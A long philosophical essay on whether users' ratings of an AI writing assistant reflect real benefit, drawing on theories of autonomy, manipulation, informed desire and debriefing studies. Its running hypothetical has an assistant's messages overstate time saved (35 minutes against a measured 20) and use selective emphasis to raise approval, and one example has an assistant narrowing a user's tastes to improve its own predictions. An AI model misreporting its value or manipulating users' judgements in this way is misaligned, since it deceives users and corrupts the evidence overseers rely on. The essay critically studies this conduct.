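Several philosophers have tried to say which ways of acquiring values undermine autonomy. Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two imaginary philosophy professors, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she values such work above almost everything else. Beth has other interests until their dean has her secretly brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Both women now want the same things, for reasons that seem the same to them, but Mele holds that only Ann wants them autonomously, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life.

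John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is someone's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided that nothing blocked her ability to reflect. Christman (2025), *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, cites his own work and Mele's on influences that effectively prevent reflection, and doubts that the oppressed people in the usual examples were influenced in this way. A message about saved minutes doesn't prevent reflection, since users can still think about its claim. If only brainwashing and similar influences discredited approval, hardly anything a writing assistant does would discredit it. David Enoch argues instead that preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous. That would explain the case of the altruistic host, but it is not obvious what injustice a cheerful product message involves.

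In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) offers a criterion that fits an assistant better. He starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster, who made this example famous in philosophy, contrasted the fox with someone who knowingly adjusts her wishes to what she can get. Both adapt their preferences to limited options, but only the fox seems to have lost some autonomy.

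Colburn thinks an influence on a preference undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that the explanation of the preference is *necessarily* hidden from the person who has it. In such cases, the person has not decided on the preference for herself. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realised that he believes it only because they are out of reach. For Colburn, it is not enough that the fox's change was unconscious, because people do not consciously decide to be hungry either, and nobody thinks that a wish for dinner threatens their autonomy. A hungry woman can learn why she wants food and go on wanting it. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, makes the absence of covert explanations the mark of an authentic preference.

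Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum applied a related idea to digital products in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Their account is about one party influencing another, whereas Colburn's also covers the fox, who influenced himself.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. Such preferences can be harmless. For example, a coach might tell a nervous runner that she looks strong today, which encourages her only because she doesn't know he says it to everyone. She may be better off for it, but her opinion of how well he judges runners would be less reliable than that of a runner who knew his habits. The company wants to use its users' approval as evidence about the assistant, and approval that depends on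 users' ignorance is weaker evidence whether or not covertly formed preferences are bad to have.

In his later essay, Pettigrew puts less weight on secrecy and more on how much room an influence leaves for someone to make up her own mind. His example is Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from an unjust society and an insistent partner. Looking after the child forces Holt to pay close attention to what parents do. Play that used to seem dull and repetitive now seems like a way of forming a bond, and Holt's preferences change. Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to a second child would then be fully effective. The pressure was unjust, but it brought Holt into contact with parenthood and left Holt to judge it. A threat of punishment leaves much less room for judgement. A society that controls what people hear may leave them room to judge but without the resources they need,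 such as other ways of thinking about the matter.

This suggests a difference between two messages the writing assistant could send, though both might raise the user's rating. Showing her paragraph before and after the edit lets her compare the versions, which gives her more to judge with than telling her that the edit saved 25 minutes.

### Checks on an assistant

These accounts suggest four checks on anything an assistant does that might change how users judge it. Does the user know about the influence? Would it still work if she knew? Did she ask for it? Can she stop it? Suppose the company in the example turned the messages on for everyone, did not explain how it counts minutes, and put an off switch in the settings.

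| Check | Result for the messages |
|---|---|
| Does the user know about the influence? | Only in part. She sees each message, but she does not know how the company counts minutes or whether it hopes to raise her rating. |
| Would it still work if she knew? | Nobody knows until the company tells some users and compares their ratings with the others'. |
| Did she ask for it? | No. She asked for help with her reports. |
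| Can she stop it? | Yes, from now on, but turning the messages off does not undo their effect on her so far. |

The second check is the most informative but needs the most work. The company could add a note for a random group of users, explaining why it shows the messages and how it counts. If that group's average settled at 5.4 while everyone else's stayed at 6.2, up to 0.8 points would seem to depend on users not knowing what the note reveals. The true figure might be smaller, since some users would lower their ratings because the note annoyed them. If the two averages stayed equal, the influence would not depend on concealment, though it might still be bad.

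Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a version of the disclosure check. It calls it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable sharing, or that it expects the person to be upset to learn about. It defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. It also counts technically true statements and selective emphasis as deceptive if they are meant to create a false impression. A message that reported the minutes saved on good days and left out the bad days could break that rule even if every number in it were accurate.

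The red flag is only a heuristic, and according to the constitution, the line between manipulation and respectful influence can be hard to draw. Honest influence can upset people, as an accurate remark about their drinking might, and they may not mind manipulation they have come to like. The heuristic applies to Claude's own attempts to influence someone, so it would not obviously catch a message that a company's interface adds afterwards.

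The constitution's other relevant statement allows reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, except when the person has said they want to improve their own abilities or Claude can otherwise reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. It does not specify when the reflection should take place. Someone might endorse their reliance after six months of messages but not have endorsed it beforehand. The statement about manipulation helps here because it gives a reason to distrust reflection that the assistant has distorted. Both statements describe aims, and although Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, it warns that the model's behaviour may not always match it.

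Some researchers score assistants on how they influence users. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support users' agency, takes off five points if an assistant directly pressures a user to abandon a stated value, and three for subtle tactics, which include counterarguments the user did not ask for. Someone who thinks concealment is the main problem would probably penalise subtle tactics more than direct pressure, and would not penalise an open counterargument at all. The scoring seems to depend more on whether the user invited the influence. Repeating a user's false statement as true carries a larger penalty of ten points.

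How a user's approval was formed is harder to judge from a transcript. *Who's in Charge?* used a classifier on real conversations with Claude, 1.5 million of them according to Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026). The classifier's instructions allow for people who properly refine their values through dialogue. It records an actual distortion only when there is evidence that the AI caused a shift that the user does not endorse or that conflicts with her authentic values. Regret is easier to find in a transcript than a conflict with authentic values, but a user whom the assistant has thoroughly changed may feel no regret, which is also a problem with relying on later verdicts.

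### Asking users how they want to change

The company could ask its users which kinds of influence they consider legitimate, instead of relying on a philosopher's account. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish "meta-preferences", which are preferences about what to prefer, from "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how one's preferences form. Someone who has racist instincts and wishes she did not has a meta-preference. A user with a preference-change preference might be glad to learn to care more about speed through her own deadlines, but object to picking it up from product messages.

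Franklin and colleagues agree with Colburn that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have their preferences. They also cite the European Union's 2021 draft AI Act, which would have banned subliminal techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. Influence that inflates a user's rating of a writing assistant would probably not meet that description. A user's own wishes about how she changes can rule out much milder influence than a law does.

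They also have a point against any account that appeals to what people would want under ideal conditions. Calling any conditions ideal expresses a meta-preference that not everyone shares. Some people feel their true preferences come out in more emotional moments. A process test that required everyone to form their approval by cool reflection would override these people's view of how they should make up their minds.

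An assistant might change these preferences too. A user who disliked the idea of the messages could grow fond of them and stop minding how they affect her. Asking her after six months would then have the same problem as relying on her later verdicts. The company would do better to ask before she sees any messages, perhaps whether she would mind if they changed what she looks for in good writing. Her answer would carry some weight but could not settle everything. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

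### Limits on how far an assistant may move people

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran give parts of the process test a mathematical form in *Constructive Alignment*. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within constraints. One is that the person should not regret the final result, which by itself is close to the later-verdict view. Two others, bounded influence and epistemic integrity, apply to the process that leads to that result.

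Bounded influence compares the person's preferences under the system with what they would have been under a baseline. Let θ_t now stand for the person's preferences at time t, π again for the system's policy, and π₀ for the baseline. The gap between the two at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where E is the expected value and d is some measure of distance. The system must keep within two limits:

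Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

B is a budget for total influence over the whole period, and δ_max is the most influence the system may have at any one step. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap at each moment. That makes it stricter against slow flattery than a speed limit would be, because small daily shifts eventually add up to a large gap.

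Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the baseline open, and much depends on it. Suppose a user starts by giving speed 40% of the weight when she judges the writing assistant. The messages raise this by two percentage points a month, so it reaches 52% after six months. Let B be 50 and δ_max be 15, with the gap measured in percentage points at the end of each month.

| Baseline | Weight on speed after six months under the baseline | Largest gap | Sum of gaps | Do the messages pass? |
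|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same assistant without messages | 40% | 12 | 42 | Yes |
| An honest human editor, who persuades her to care slightly less about speed | 34% | 18 | 63 | No |
| A rival assistant with similar messages | 52% | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The messages and their effect on her are the same in all three rows, so a company that could choose the baseline could determine the verdict. If every product showed such messages, a comparison with ordinary products would find nothing wrong.

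The budget can also penalise good teaching. If a writing class permanently raises the weight a pupil gives to clarity by five points, she stays five points away from where she would have been without it. At five points a month, the class uses up a budget of 50 in ten months, even if it taught her everything on the first day. Kanwal and Tran's human-tutor baseline would solve this problem, but only if someone decides in advance that the case counts as education. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. An assistant that helped someone stop drinking would move her far from that baseline.

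The epistemic-integrity constraint applies to the factual beliefs on which preferences depend. If e(b_t) is the error in such a belief at time t, the system must satisfy

E[e(b_{t+1})] ≤ e(b_t)

for every belief that influences the person's preferences. On average, then, the system may not make her more mistaken. If the user who now believes in a saving of 35 minutes used to have the right figure, 20, her error has risen from 0 to 15 minutes and the messages fail. If she had thought it saved only 5 and now thinks it saves 18, her error has fallen from 15 to 2 and they pass. The error of the user who only came to care more about speed hasn't changed, so only the limits on influence could object to what happened to her.

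The constraint covers something the four checks miss, since it can be violated even when the user knows about the influence and asked for it. But someone has to know the true saving to apply it, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited. A strict reading would also forbid some ordinary teaching. Teachers often give beginners a simple rule that is not quite true and correct it later, which leaves some pupils more mistaken for a while than they were before.

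### Habits with no manipulator

People's standards can change without anyone trying to change them, although the term "hidden influence" suggests that someone is hiding something. For example, someone who uses a writing assistant every day gets used to it, starts to find writing without it slow, and rates the assistant more highly. Franklin and colleagues point out that people's behaviour often creates their preferences.

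In an experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked with an AI "thinking partner" for at most ten minutes. The conversation didn't name any values and wasn't meant to persuade anyone. Participants' reported value priorities still shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than those of a control group that didn't interact with the AI, an effect similar in size to those of interventions designed to change people's values. The shift faded quickly, and it concerned values in general, not opinions of the assistant. The experiment shows that an influence can change the values people report even when it isn't meant to persuade them, but it doesn't show that conversation forms lasting habits.

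An assistant's training could also have this effect without anyone intending it. In one of Ammann's examples, an assistant predicts what its user wants to eat. It could become more accurate by gradually narrowing her tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries.

A process test can deal with such cases if it does not require someone to be at fault. Ammann would ask whether the user could have changed course, and Colburn would ask whether her preference depends on her not knowing its explanation. Many habits pass Colburn's test easily. For example, people say they prefer a keyboard layout because they are used to it, and they still prefer it. The burger habit might not pass, because the user might stop liking burgers if she learned how she came to like them.

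But approval that comes from habit can pass this test even if the product is no better. If users rate the assistant at 6.2 because they are used to it, and would readily admit this, nobody has manipulated them. Yet the assistant may be saving them the same amount of time as before. Showing that a rating was formed without manipulation removes one reason to distrust it, but does not establish that the benefit rose.

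### Agreeing to a process without foreseeing its result

A user might also agree to an influence without knowing what it will do to her. Suppose she turns on a coaching mode advertised as a way to write faster. She has read how it works and can turn it off at any time. A year later she writes faster but no longer enjoys lingering over a sentence, which used to be her favourite part of the job. She passes all four checks, but she might not have turned the mode on if she had known this would happen.

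*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul on transformative experiences, which can substantially change what a person values. The paper adds that such experiences are mostly inaccessible to AI assistants, so an assistant could not reliably warn a user about them. It proposes that assistants quickly update their picture of what a user values, to avoid anchoring the user to present values. That would help when the change comes from elsewhere in the user's life, but if the assistant caused the change, a quick update would only make the assistant serve the new values sooner.

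Supporters of a process test can reply that consent should be renewed regularly. The coaching mode could ask the user again every month and show her what she said at the start about the parts of writing she enjoyed. This is a reasonable safeguard against changes she would notice and regret. It helps less once she has stopped caring about slow sentences, because she can still turn the coaching off but no longer wants to. Ammann's requirement that people be able to change course therefore protects them mainly early on, while they still have some of their old values.

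The requirement may also rule out some good changes, since certain treatments and commitments work only if people can't back out halfway. Defenders of the test could accept this loss, because a company that wants to change its users' values irreversibly, for their own good, is more likely to be wrong than to have found an exception.

### Open persuasion that still misleads

Users can misjudge an assistant even when the company is open about how it influences them. Praise can please people who know it is insincere, and a large number can impress people who know how it was calculated. Suppose a user asks the writing assistant for a monthly tally of the time it has saved her. The company explains that the tally compares her time with an estimate for writing the same reports without software. She understands this and could stop the tally at any time. Without this assistant, she would have used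 another that saved her nearly as much time. But she remembers the large number, forgets how it was calculated, and gives the assistant a 6.

The company passes all four checks, although her belief about the benefit is badly wrong. Its conduct would violate the epistemic-integrity constraint, and might also violate the constitution's rule against selective emphasis, if the company chose that comparison because it was flattering. A supporter of the process test could adopt a similar rule that no process is legitimate if it withholds facts that matter to the user's judgement. To apply the rule, someone would have to identify those facts, and the natural way is to ask whether learning them would change her mind. The answer depends on what she would think with better information, which can't be determined from her history alone.

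A supporter of this view could keep the test about how approval was formed by counting only facts that the company knew and held back. The test would then catch a company that measured a saving of 20 minutes and advertised 35, but not one that advertised 35 because its engineers had made a mistake and believed that figure. The second company's users would have formed their approval through an open and honest process, but based on a false number.

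## The view that approval must survive fuller information

A company that mistakenly advertised that its assistant saves users 35 minutes a week could correct the figure to 20 minutes in one email. It could then ask users again whether they are glad they use the assistant as they do. Under an information test, only the new answer counts, provided that users have also learned how the assistant influenced them.

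The test asks for less than the ideal conditions behind "as judged by themselves", since the user needs better information but not perfect reasoning. It also fits the earlier formula for a rating, s(b(B)). If the user takes in what she learns, her belief about the benefit comes to match the benefit, so b(B) = B and her new rating is s(B). The difference,

s(b(B)) − s(B),

is the part of her approval that rested on a mistake.

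Suppose that before the release, four users each knew the assistant saved them 20 minutes a week and rated it 5. All four now rate it 6, for different reasons.

| What happened to her | True saving now | Saving she believes in | Rating before disclosure | Rating after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suggestions improved and she noticed | 35 | 35 | 6 | 6 |
| The messages misled her | 20 | 35 | 6 | 5 |
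| The suggestions got worse and the messages hid it | 10 | 35 | 6 | 4 |
| The messages made her care more about speed | 20 | 20 | 6 | 6 |

The test is appealing because, as the first three rows show, correcting a false belief lowers approval that rests on it and leaves approval that rests on benefit unchanged. Some users of Claude did rate conversations favourably even after acting on false beliefs they had formed there. The test cannot tell the fourth user from the first, because the fourth already had the right figure.

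### Where the test comes from

The idea began as a theory of what is good for a person. Getting what we want often does us good, but we want some things only because we are ignorant or confused. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by exposing it to the facts and seeing whether it lasts. Sennett recounts in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt noticed several therapies change what patients do partly by confronting them with facts and logic. Brandt kept only that part in his own version, "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly goes over the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not.

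The repetition matters because people can know a fact without being much affected by it. A user might read once that the assistant saves her 20 minutes and still feel that it saves her hours.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, treats the idea as a kind of advice. He imagines a version of a person, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to get what he wants. What is good for the actual person, A, is roughly what A+ would want A to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

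Railton asks what A+, the fully informed version of a person A, would want for A rather than for himself, because knowledge changes what a person needs. A user who knew everything would not need an assistant to check a figure for her, but she could still want her ordinary self to have that help.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why better-informed wishes should count for more if a person's wishes are what make things good for her. We change the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really for the thing as it is. He compares informing a desire to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. She clears her palate between flavours so that she responds to each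 flavour and not to her toothpaste, and nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand.

The company can use either argument. It wants to use ratings as evidence of benefit, so it has the ordinary reason Enoch describes to correct whatever distorts them. Sobel's reply also explains what is wrong with a 6 from someone who believes the 35-minute figure, which is that she approves of an assistant that does not exist.

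The information test catches honest mistakes, which a process test can miss. But approval can pass the information test even if it formed badly, for example if a company designed a manipulative message and the figure in it happened to be right.

### Objections to the fully informed judge

J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that there is no single correct way to present a fact. Different presentations can be accurate and vivid and still leave a person with different desires. For example, saving 20 minutes a week is the same as saving about 17 hours a year, or less than 1% of a 40-hour week, but a user might be pleased by the 17 hours and unimpressed by the 1%.

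The company could give each description to a random group of users. If the groups' ratings were close, Velleman's objection would make little practical difference. If they ranged from 5.0 to 5.9, there would be no single figure for what informed users think, and the company should report the range. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar lesson about idealised values in *On the limits of idealized values*. People can give different amounts of authority to different hypothetical versions of themselves, but he doubts that any version supplies a privileged standard.

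A deeper objection is that nobody could be fully informed in the required sense. To compare two lives properly, the judge seems to need to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel argued in 1994 that someone who has had many first kisses could no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone would. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that some points of view exclude each other, so no one could occupy them all at once and compare them.

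*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate by the writer Gwern, describes two ways the judge might compare lives by living them. If the judge lives them one after another and remembers each, memories of the earlier lives distort the later ones. If the judge forgets each life before starting the next, this distortion is avoided, but the judge may reach different verdicts at different times, which someone must then weigh against each other. The summary also includes replies from Stephen Campbell, who proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being precise, and Anton Tupa, who argued that a judge could know what a life is like without taking up its point of view.

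These replies are fairly convincing for a writing assistant, because the user is comparing two ways of working and a rough answer would do. But a small version of the first-kiss problem remains. Suppose someone who has used the assistant every day for two years tries a week without it. She learns what it is like to lose the assistant when she is out of practice at writing without it, which is different from never having had it, so the week will probably make the assistant look more valuable than it is.

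Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises Rosati's further worry that full information might change a person so much that she could say the informed version "is not really her", and see no reason to care what that version wants. Shemmer adds a related case in which someone's fully informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer suggests that the informed self should give only advice that it could in principle justify to the actual person, or at least to somebody that person has good reason to trust.

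In a survey, the informed judge is the actual user after reading a page of facts. She knows far less than A+ but is still recognisably herself. Shemmer's condition is still useful, because the company can ask her why her rating changed. If she answers, "I thought it saved me twice as much", she has given a reason that her earlier self would have accepted.

### Correcting beliefs without purifying preferences

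Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that even if facts can correct a preference, we shouldn't go on to correct for everything else that might distort it, such as impatience or habit. In his example from *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine and didn't want poison, so we can say that she made a mistake by her own preferences. His other example is a friend with borderline diabetes who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a party and regrets it the next morning. The friend knew what was in the mousse. To call her choice a mistake by her own "true" preferences, someone has to decide that her preferences in the morning are more truly hers than her preferences at the party.

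Hausman thinks behavioural economics gives good reason not to decide this. People often have no stable ranking of their options and make one up when they have to choose. An economist who "purifies" such preferences invents a ranking and attributes it to the chooser.

This is a good reason to keep the information test narrow. A user who believes the 35-minute figure resembles Gertrude, and the company can correct her without any theory of her deeper wishes. A user who has come to prefer speed to sounding like herself is more like the friend with the mousse, and the company should not claim that her real self prefers the slower prose.

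Hausman's argument also limits what the test can show about Gertrude's counterparts. A user who had no settled view of what good help is worth will construct her answer after the disclosure, just as she did before it. The new answer is better informed, but it may still depend on how the question is worded. Hausman treats people's approval only as evidence about their welfare, and he would judge nudges by cautious generalisations, such as that better health is good for most people.

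### What users would learn, from whom and when

A disclosure for the writing assistant might contain four facts about each user's own record.

| Fact | What one user might read |
|---|---|
| Measured time saved | You save about 20 minutes a week, after subtracting the time you spend undoing edits. |
| Error rates | Of every 100 suggestions you accepted, 31 removed a mistake and 4 introduced one. |
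| What she can still do unaided | You take 70 minutes to write a two-page report without the assistant. A year ago you took 60. |
| How the assistant described its own value | You received 58 messages about time saved. They put your saving at 35 minutes a week because they ignored the time you spent undoing edits. |

Someone has to measure all this before it can be disclosed, but the company still needs the rating because the measurements don't include how much each item matters to the user. One user won't mind that she now takes ten minutes longer to write without the assistant, while another, who has a job interview with a writing test next month, will. The disclosure lets each of them weigh the items for herself.

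Brandt's rules for his procedure are a good guide to who should present the facts. According to Sennett, he excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods, because each could bring in someone else's values along with the facts. The assistant should therefore not present the facts, since its own influence is in question. Nor should the company, which has an interest in a high rating, or a well-known critic of AI, whose prestige could sway users. An outside research group could send users a plain page of figures after both the company and a critic had checked the wording. The page would have to leave out evaluative words, such as "impressive" or the "only" in "only 20 minutes".

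The group should ask for ratings before the disclosure, immediately after it, and again some weeks later, with the messages switched off in the meantime. Immediate ratings may reflect surprise or irritation. Waiting gives users time to notice whether the figures match their own experience, and is closer to Brandt's repeated exposure. The messages should be off during the wait because users would otherwise hear the old claim every day and the correction only once.

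### One rating that falls and one that holds

Suppose the research group sends this disclosure to 1,000 users chosen at random, whose approval rating averages 6.2. A month later their average is 5.1. Another 1,000 users, who stopped receiving the messages but got no disclosure, now average 6.1. The disclosure therefore seems to have lowered approval by about 1.0 point and removed most of the original rise from 5.0. The company should not advertise 6.2 as a sign that the new version helps people more.

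In another hypothetical case, the assistant really does save 35 minutes a week, as the messages said, and the new suggestions introduce fewer mistakes than the old ones did. A month later, the users who receive these facts average 6.1, the same as the comparison group. Their approval has survived fuller information, as it should in this case.

But approval could also hold at 6.1 if users learned that the true saving was 20 minutes and gave the same rating as before. That would be less reassuring, and the average rating alone doesn't distinguish it from the good result, although the disclosed figures do. Since each user receives her own figure, the group could learn more by comparing users. People who learn that they save 5 minutes a week should end up less enthusiastic, on average, than people who learn that they save 40. If both kinds of user still give a 6.2, their approval does not seem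 to depend on the time saved.

Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives knowledge of the facts, and he accepted that this includes desires people learned so early and so firmly that nothing can shift them. Sennett notes that, on this definition, the craving of an alcoholic who has lost his job and family and still can't stop may count as rational. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. Approval that stays at 6.2 whatever users learn would belong there, because the facts have not discredited it but do not support it either.

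### Approval that outlives the correction

A user might go on approving after a disclosure because their standard has changed, or because the correction didn't fully work. Psychologists have studied failed corrections since at least the 1960s, usually because they had deceived people in experiments and wanted to know whether telling them the truth afterwards undid the effects.

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports experiments with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, in what the experimenters presented as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenters then told each participant that she had done well or badly, a result they had assigned at random beforehand. Afterwards they explained this thoroughly. Participants understood and accepted the explanation,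 yet those who had been told they succeeded still rated their ability more highly, and expected better results in future, than those who had been told they failed. In the second experiment, observers who watched both the false feedback and the explanation also kept much of their first impression of the participant.

Ross and colleagues suspected that the way people explain events to themselves was responsible. A participant told that she did well may recall that friends confide in her and conclude that she reads people well. When she learns that the score was false, she still has the memory and the conclusion. Similarly, a user who reads that she saved 25 minutes may look for reasons why her reports now feel easier, and she could keep those reasons after the company withdraws the number.

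The experimenters also tried a longer explanation, which they called "process" debriefing. It described how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, and it generally removed participants' false beliefs about themselves.

Later work mostly points the same way. Greenspan and Loftus (2022), in *What happens after debriefing?*, review studies in which a standard explanation did not fully correct the effects of a manipulation, but explaining how the false feedback worked did better. In their own experiment with 439 people, on memory errors caused by misleading information, an explanation that named and described the particular misinformation eliminated its effect on memory. Miketta and Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, examined how well debriefings work after experiments that threaten people's self-image. In a doctoral thesis on the same subject, Miketta observes that most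 debriefings simply retract the false information, and that researchers trust them despite little evidence that they work.

Vague corrections seem to work less well than definite ones. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025), some participants cheated on a test using hints to the answers and came to overrate their own ability. Those who then got real negative feedback still overrated themselves on the second test but not on the third, while those who got ambiguous feedback, or none, were still doing so on the fourth.

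Telling users that "our time estimates may have been too high" is a poor test of their approval, because it may stay at 6.1 only because they haven't absorbed the correction. The company's disclosure should name the wrong claims, give the right figures, explain how the messages produced the wrong ones, and warn that a first impression can last even after its basis has been corrected. Similarly, if the assistant routinely called users' drafts excellent, the disclosure should show them which compliments they received and how often the assistant gave the same ones to weak drafts.

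These experiments are about people's views of their own abilities and memories. A rating of a tool may be easier to correct, because a user can check next week how long a report takes but can't easily check her social sensitivity. However, messages about saved time are partly feedback about her performance, and she received them for months, while participants in the debriefing studies usually heard the false claim once.

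To try to find out which kind of persistence it is seeing, the research group can ask the user two more questions after the disclosure. It can ask how much time she thinks the assistant saves her, and how long she expects her next report to take without it. If she answers 30 minutes to the first, the old figure is still influencing her. If she says 20 but her prediction for the report assumes a much larger saving, she has learned the right answer without believing it, much as the participants in Ross and colleagues' study accepted the truth about their scores and still expected to do well. If both answers fit a saving of 20 minutes and she still gives the assistant a 6, the correction has worked and something else explains her approval. It may be a new standard, or a real benefit that the disclosure left out, such as less worry before a deadline.

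### Approval that falls too far

A disclosure can also annoy users and so lower approval they would be right to keep. Hausman asks whether nudges might provoke resentment and backfire, and a page listing 58 self-serving messages seems at least as likely to do so. An angry user may rate the assistant lower on everything, including the help it really gave her.

Framing could do similar damage without making anyone angry. "4 suggestions in 100 introduced a mistake" and "96 in 100 introduced none" state the same fact, but a user who reads only the first may remember the assistant as careless. Railton saw the general problem that giving a person the information needed to find out her informed wishes may disturb her psychology and change what the investigator hoped to measure. He did not think this made such wishes unreal, but he thought investigators needed to understand the disturbance and allow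 for it.

Researchers can estimate the disturbance by describing the messages' purpose and method to a separate group of users whose messages happened to be accurate. These users have no false figure to correct, so if their average falls by 0.3 points relative to a comparison group, the fall presumably comes from resentment or from the wording. In the example where approval fell to 5.1, adding back 0.3 gives 5.4. That is still well below 6.2, but a third of the original rise would remain instead of almost none. The adjustment is rough because misled users probably feel more resentment than users who received accurate messages.

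It is also not obvious that all resentment should be removed from the figure. The survey asks whether users are glad they use the assistant as they do. Someone who cares about honest dealing could reasonably become less glad after learning how the messages worked, even though her reports are no worse. The company could distinguish resentment from a loss of usefulness by also asking how much the assistant helps with her reports. If that answer stays the same while her gladness falls, she is objecting to how the company treated her, and the company should listen to the objection without concluding that the assistant is less useful.

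Fuller disclosure does not necessarily make people angrier. In Greenspan and Loftus's memory experiment, participants had a more positive experience with the enhanced explanation than with the typical one. But these participants had volunteered for a study, and paying customers may be less forgiving.

### Comparing the old standpoint with the new

Facts do little to settle the case of the user who knows that she saves 20 minutes and now cares more about speed. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor offered a way to argue about such changes in his essay *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1993). He thought that we rarely have a neutral standard for ranking two outlooks, but we can often judge the move from one to the other. The move is a gain if people who have made it can explain what was wrong with the earlier outlook and why it seemed right, while people who hold the earlier outlook can't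 do the same for the later one.

One of his examples comes from physics. Followers of Aristotle struggled to explain why a thrown object keeps moving after it leaves the hand. Later physicists could explain both the motion and why it had seemed puzzling. Their predecessors had assumed that an object needs something to keep it moving. The Aristotelians had no comparable account of where the new physics went wrong.

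Taylor thought that personal changes could work in the same way. In his example, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her, and he has vaguely assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. Once he sees that people can, he is sure that he loves her. He has good reason to trust the later view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

The pupil who came to prefer short words can give an account like Joe's. She used to think long words sounded intelligent because she had met them in difficult books. She now sees that the books were difficult for other reasons and that her own long words mostly hid what she meant. Her earlier self could only reply that the teacher had talked her into the change, which doesn't explain why readers follow her new sentences more easily.

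The user who now prizes speed may be in a weaker position. She might say that she used to fuss over her style out of vanity. But her earlier self could plausibly blame the change on the message about saved minutes that she read after every task for six months. Each self can explain the other's view as a mistake, so Taylor's comparison doesn't show that she has gained anything. Nor does it show a loss, since people sometimes come to a sensible view for a poor reason.

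To use the comparison, the company could ask users before the release to write a few lines about what they want from a writing assistant. Some months later, it could show them what they wrote and ask what, if anything, they had got wrong. A user who answers "I didn't realise how much time I spent on emails nobody reads carefully" has identified an error that their earlier self could recognise, while one who answers "I just care about different things now" has not.

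A persuasive assistant could supply these explanations as well. Conspiracy theories usually include an explanation of why other people don't believe them, so a convert like Bob can confidently explain his earlier opinion. If the assistant had told users that fussing over style is vanity, many of them might now say the same. Taylor's comparison therefore needs explanations that are true as well as satisfying. Whether this user's earlier care over style was vanity depends partly on whether her readers noticed a difference when she stopped, which she can't learn by comparing her two opinions.

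## The view that approval must agree with behaviour and outcomes

A researcher could find out by giving the readers some reports from before the user stopped caring about style and some from after, without saying which were which, and asking how clear each one was. If the readers noticed no difference, that would be some evidence that the user's earlier care was wasted. The messages about saved minutes can't have swayed the readers, who never saw them.

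Supporters of the agreement test would check all approval against independent signs of benefit. They think the company should believe its users' report when those signs agree with it. A sign is independent if it would not also result from whatever might have raised the rating without helping users more.

Suppose the company starts out thinking it equally likely that the new version helps more and that only its users' judgement changed. Each sign it observes multiplies the odds in favour of more help by

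P(sign | more help) / P(sign | changed judgement).

One possible sign that the assistant helps more is that people keep using it. The company might give this a probability of 0.9 if the assistant does help more and 0.85 if the messages merely persuaded people that it does, because people who believe they are saving time act as if they are. The ratio is about 1.06, so continued use hardly changes the odds. Even a dozen signs this weak would only about double the odds, and only if they were independent. A timed trial in which users finish equally good reports faster might have a probability of 0.8 if the assistant helps more and 0.1 if it doesn't, a ratio of 8, which would raise the company's confidence from 50% to 89%.

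### What an assistant can change besides the rating

Behavioural signs are things users do, such as paying for the assistant or undoing its edits. Outcomes are what happens to their work or lives, such as how long a report takes. An assistant can influence many of these signs and outcomes without helping anyone more.

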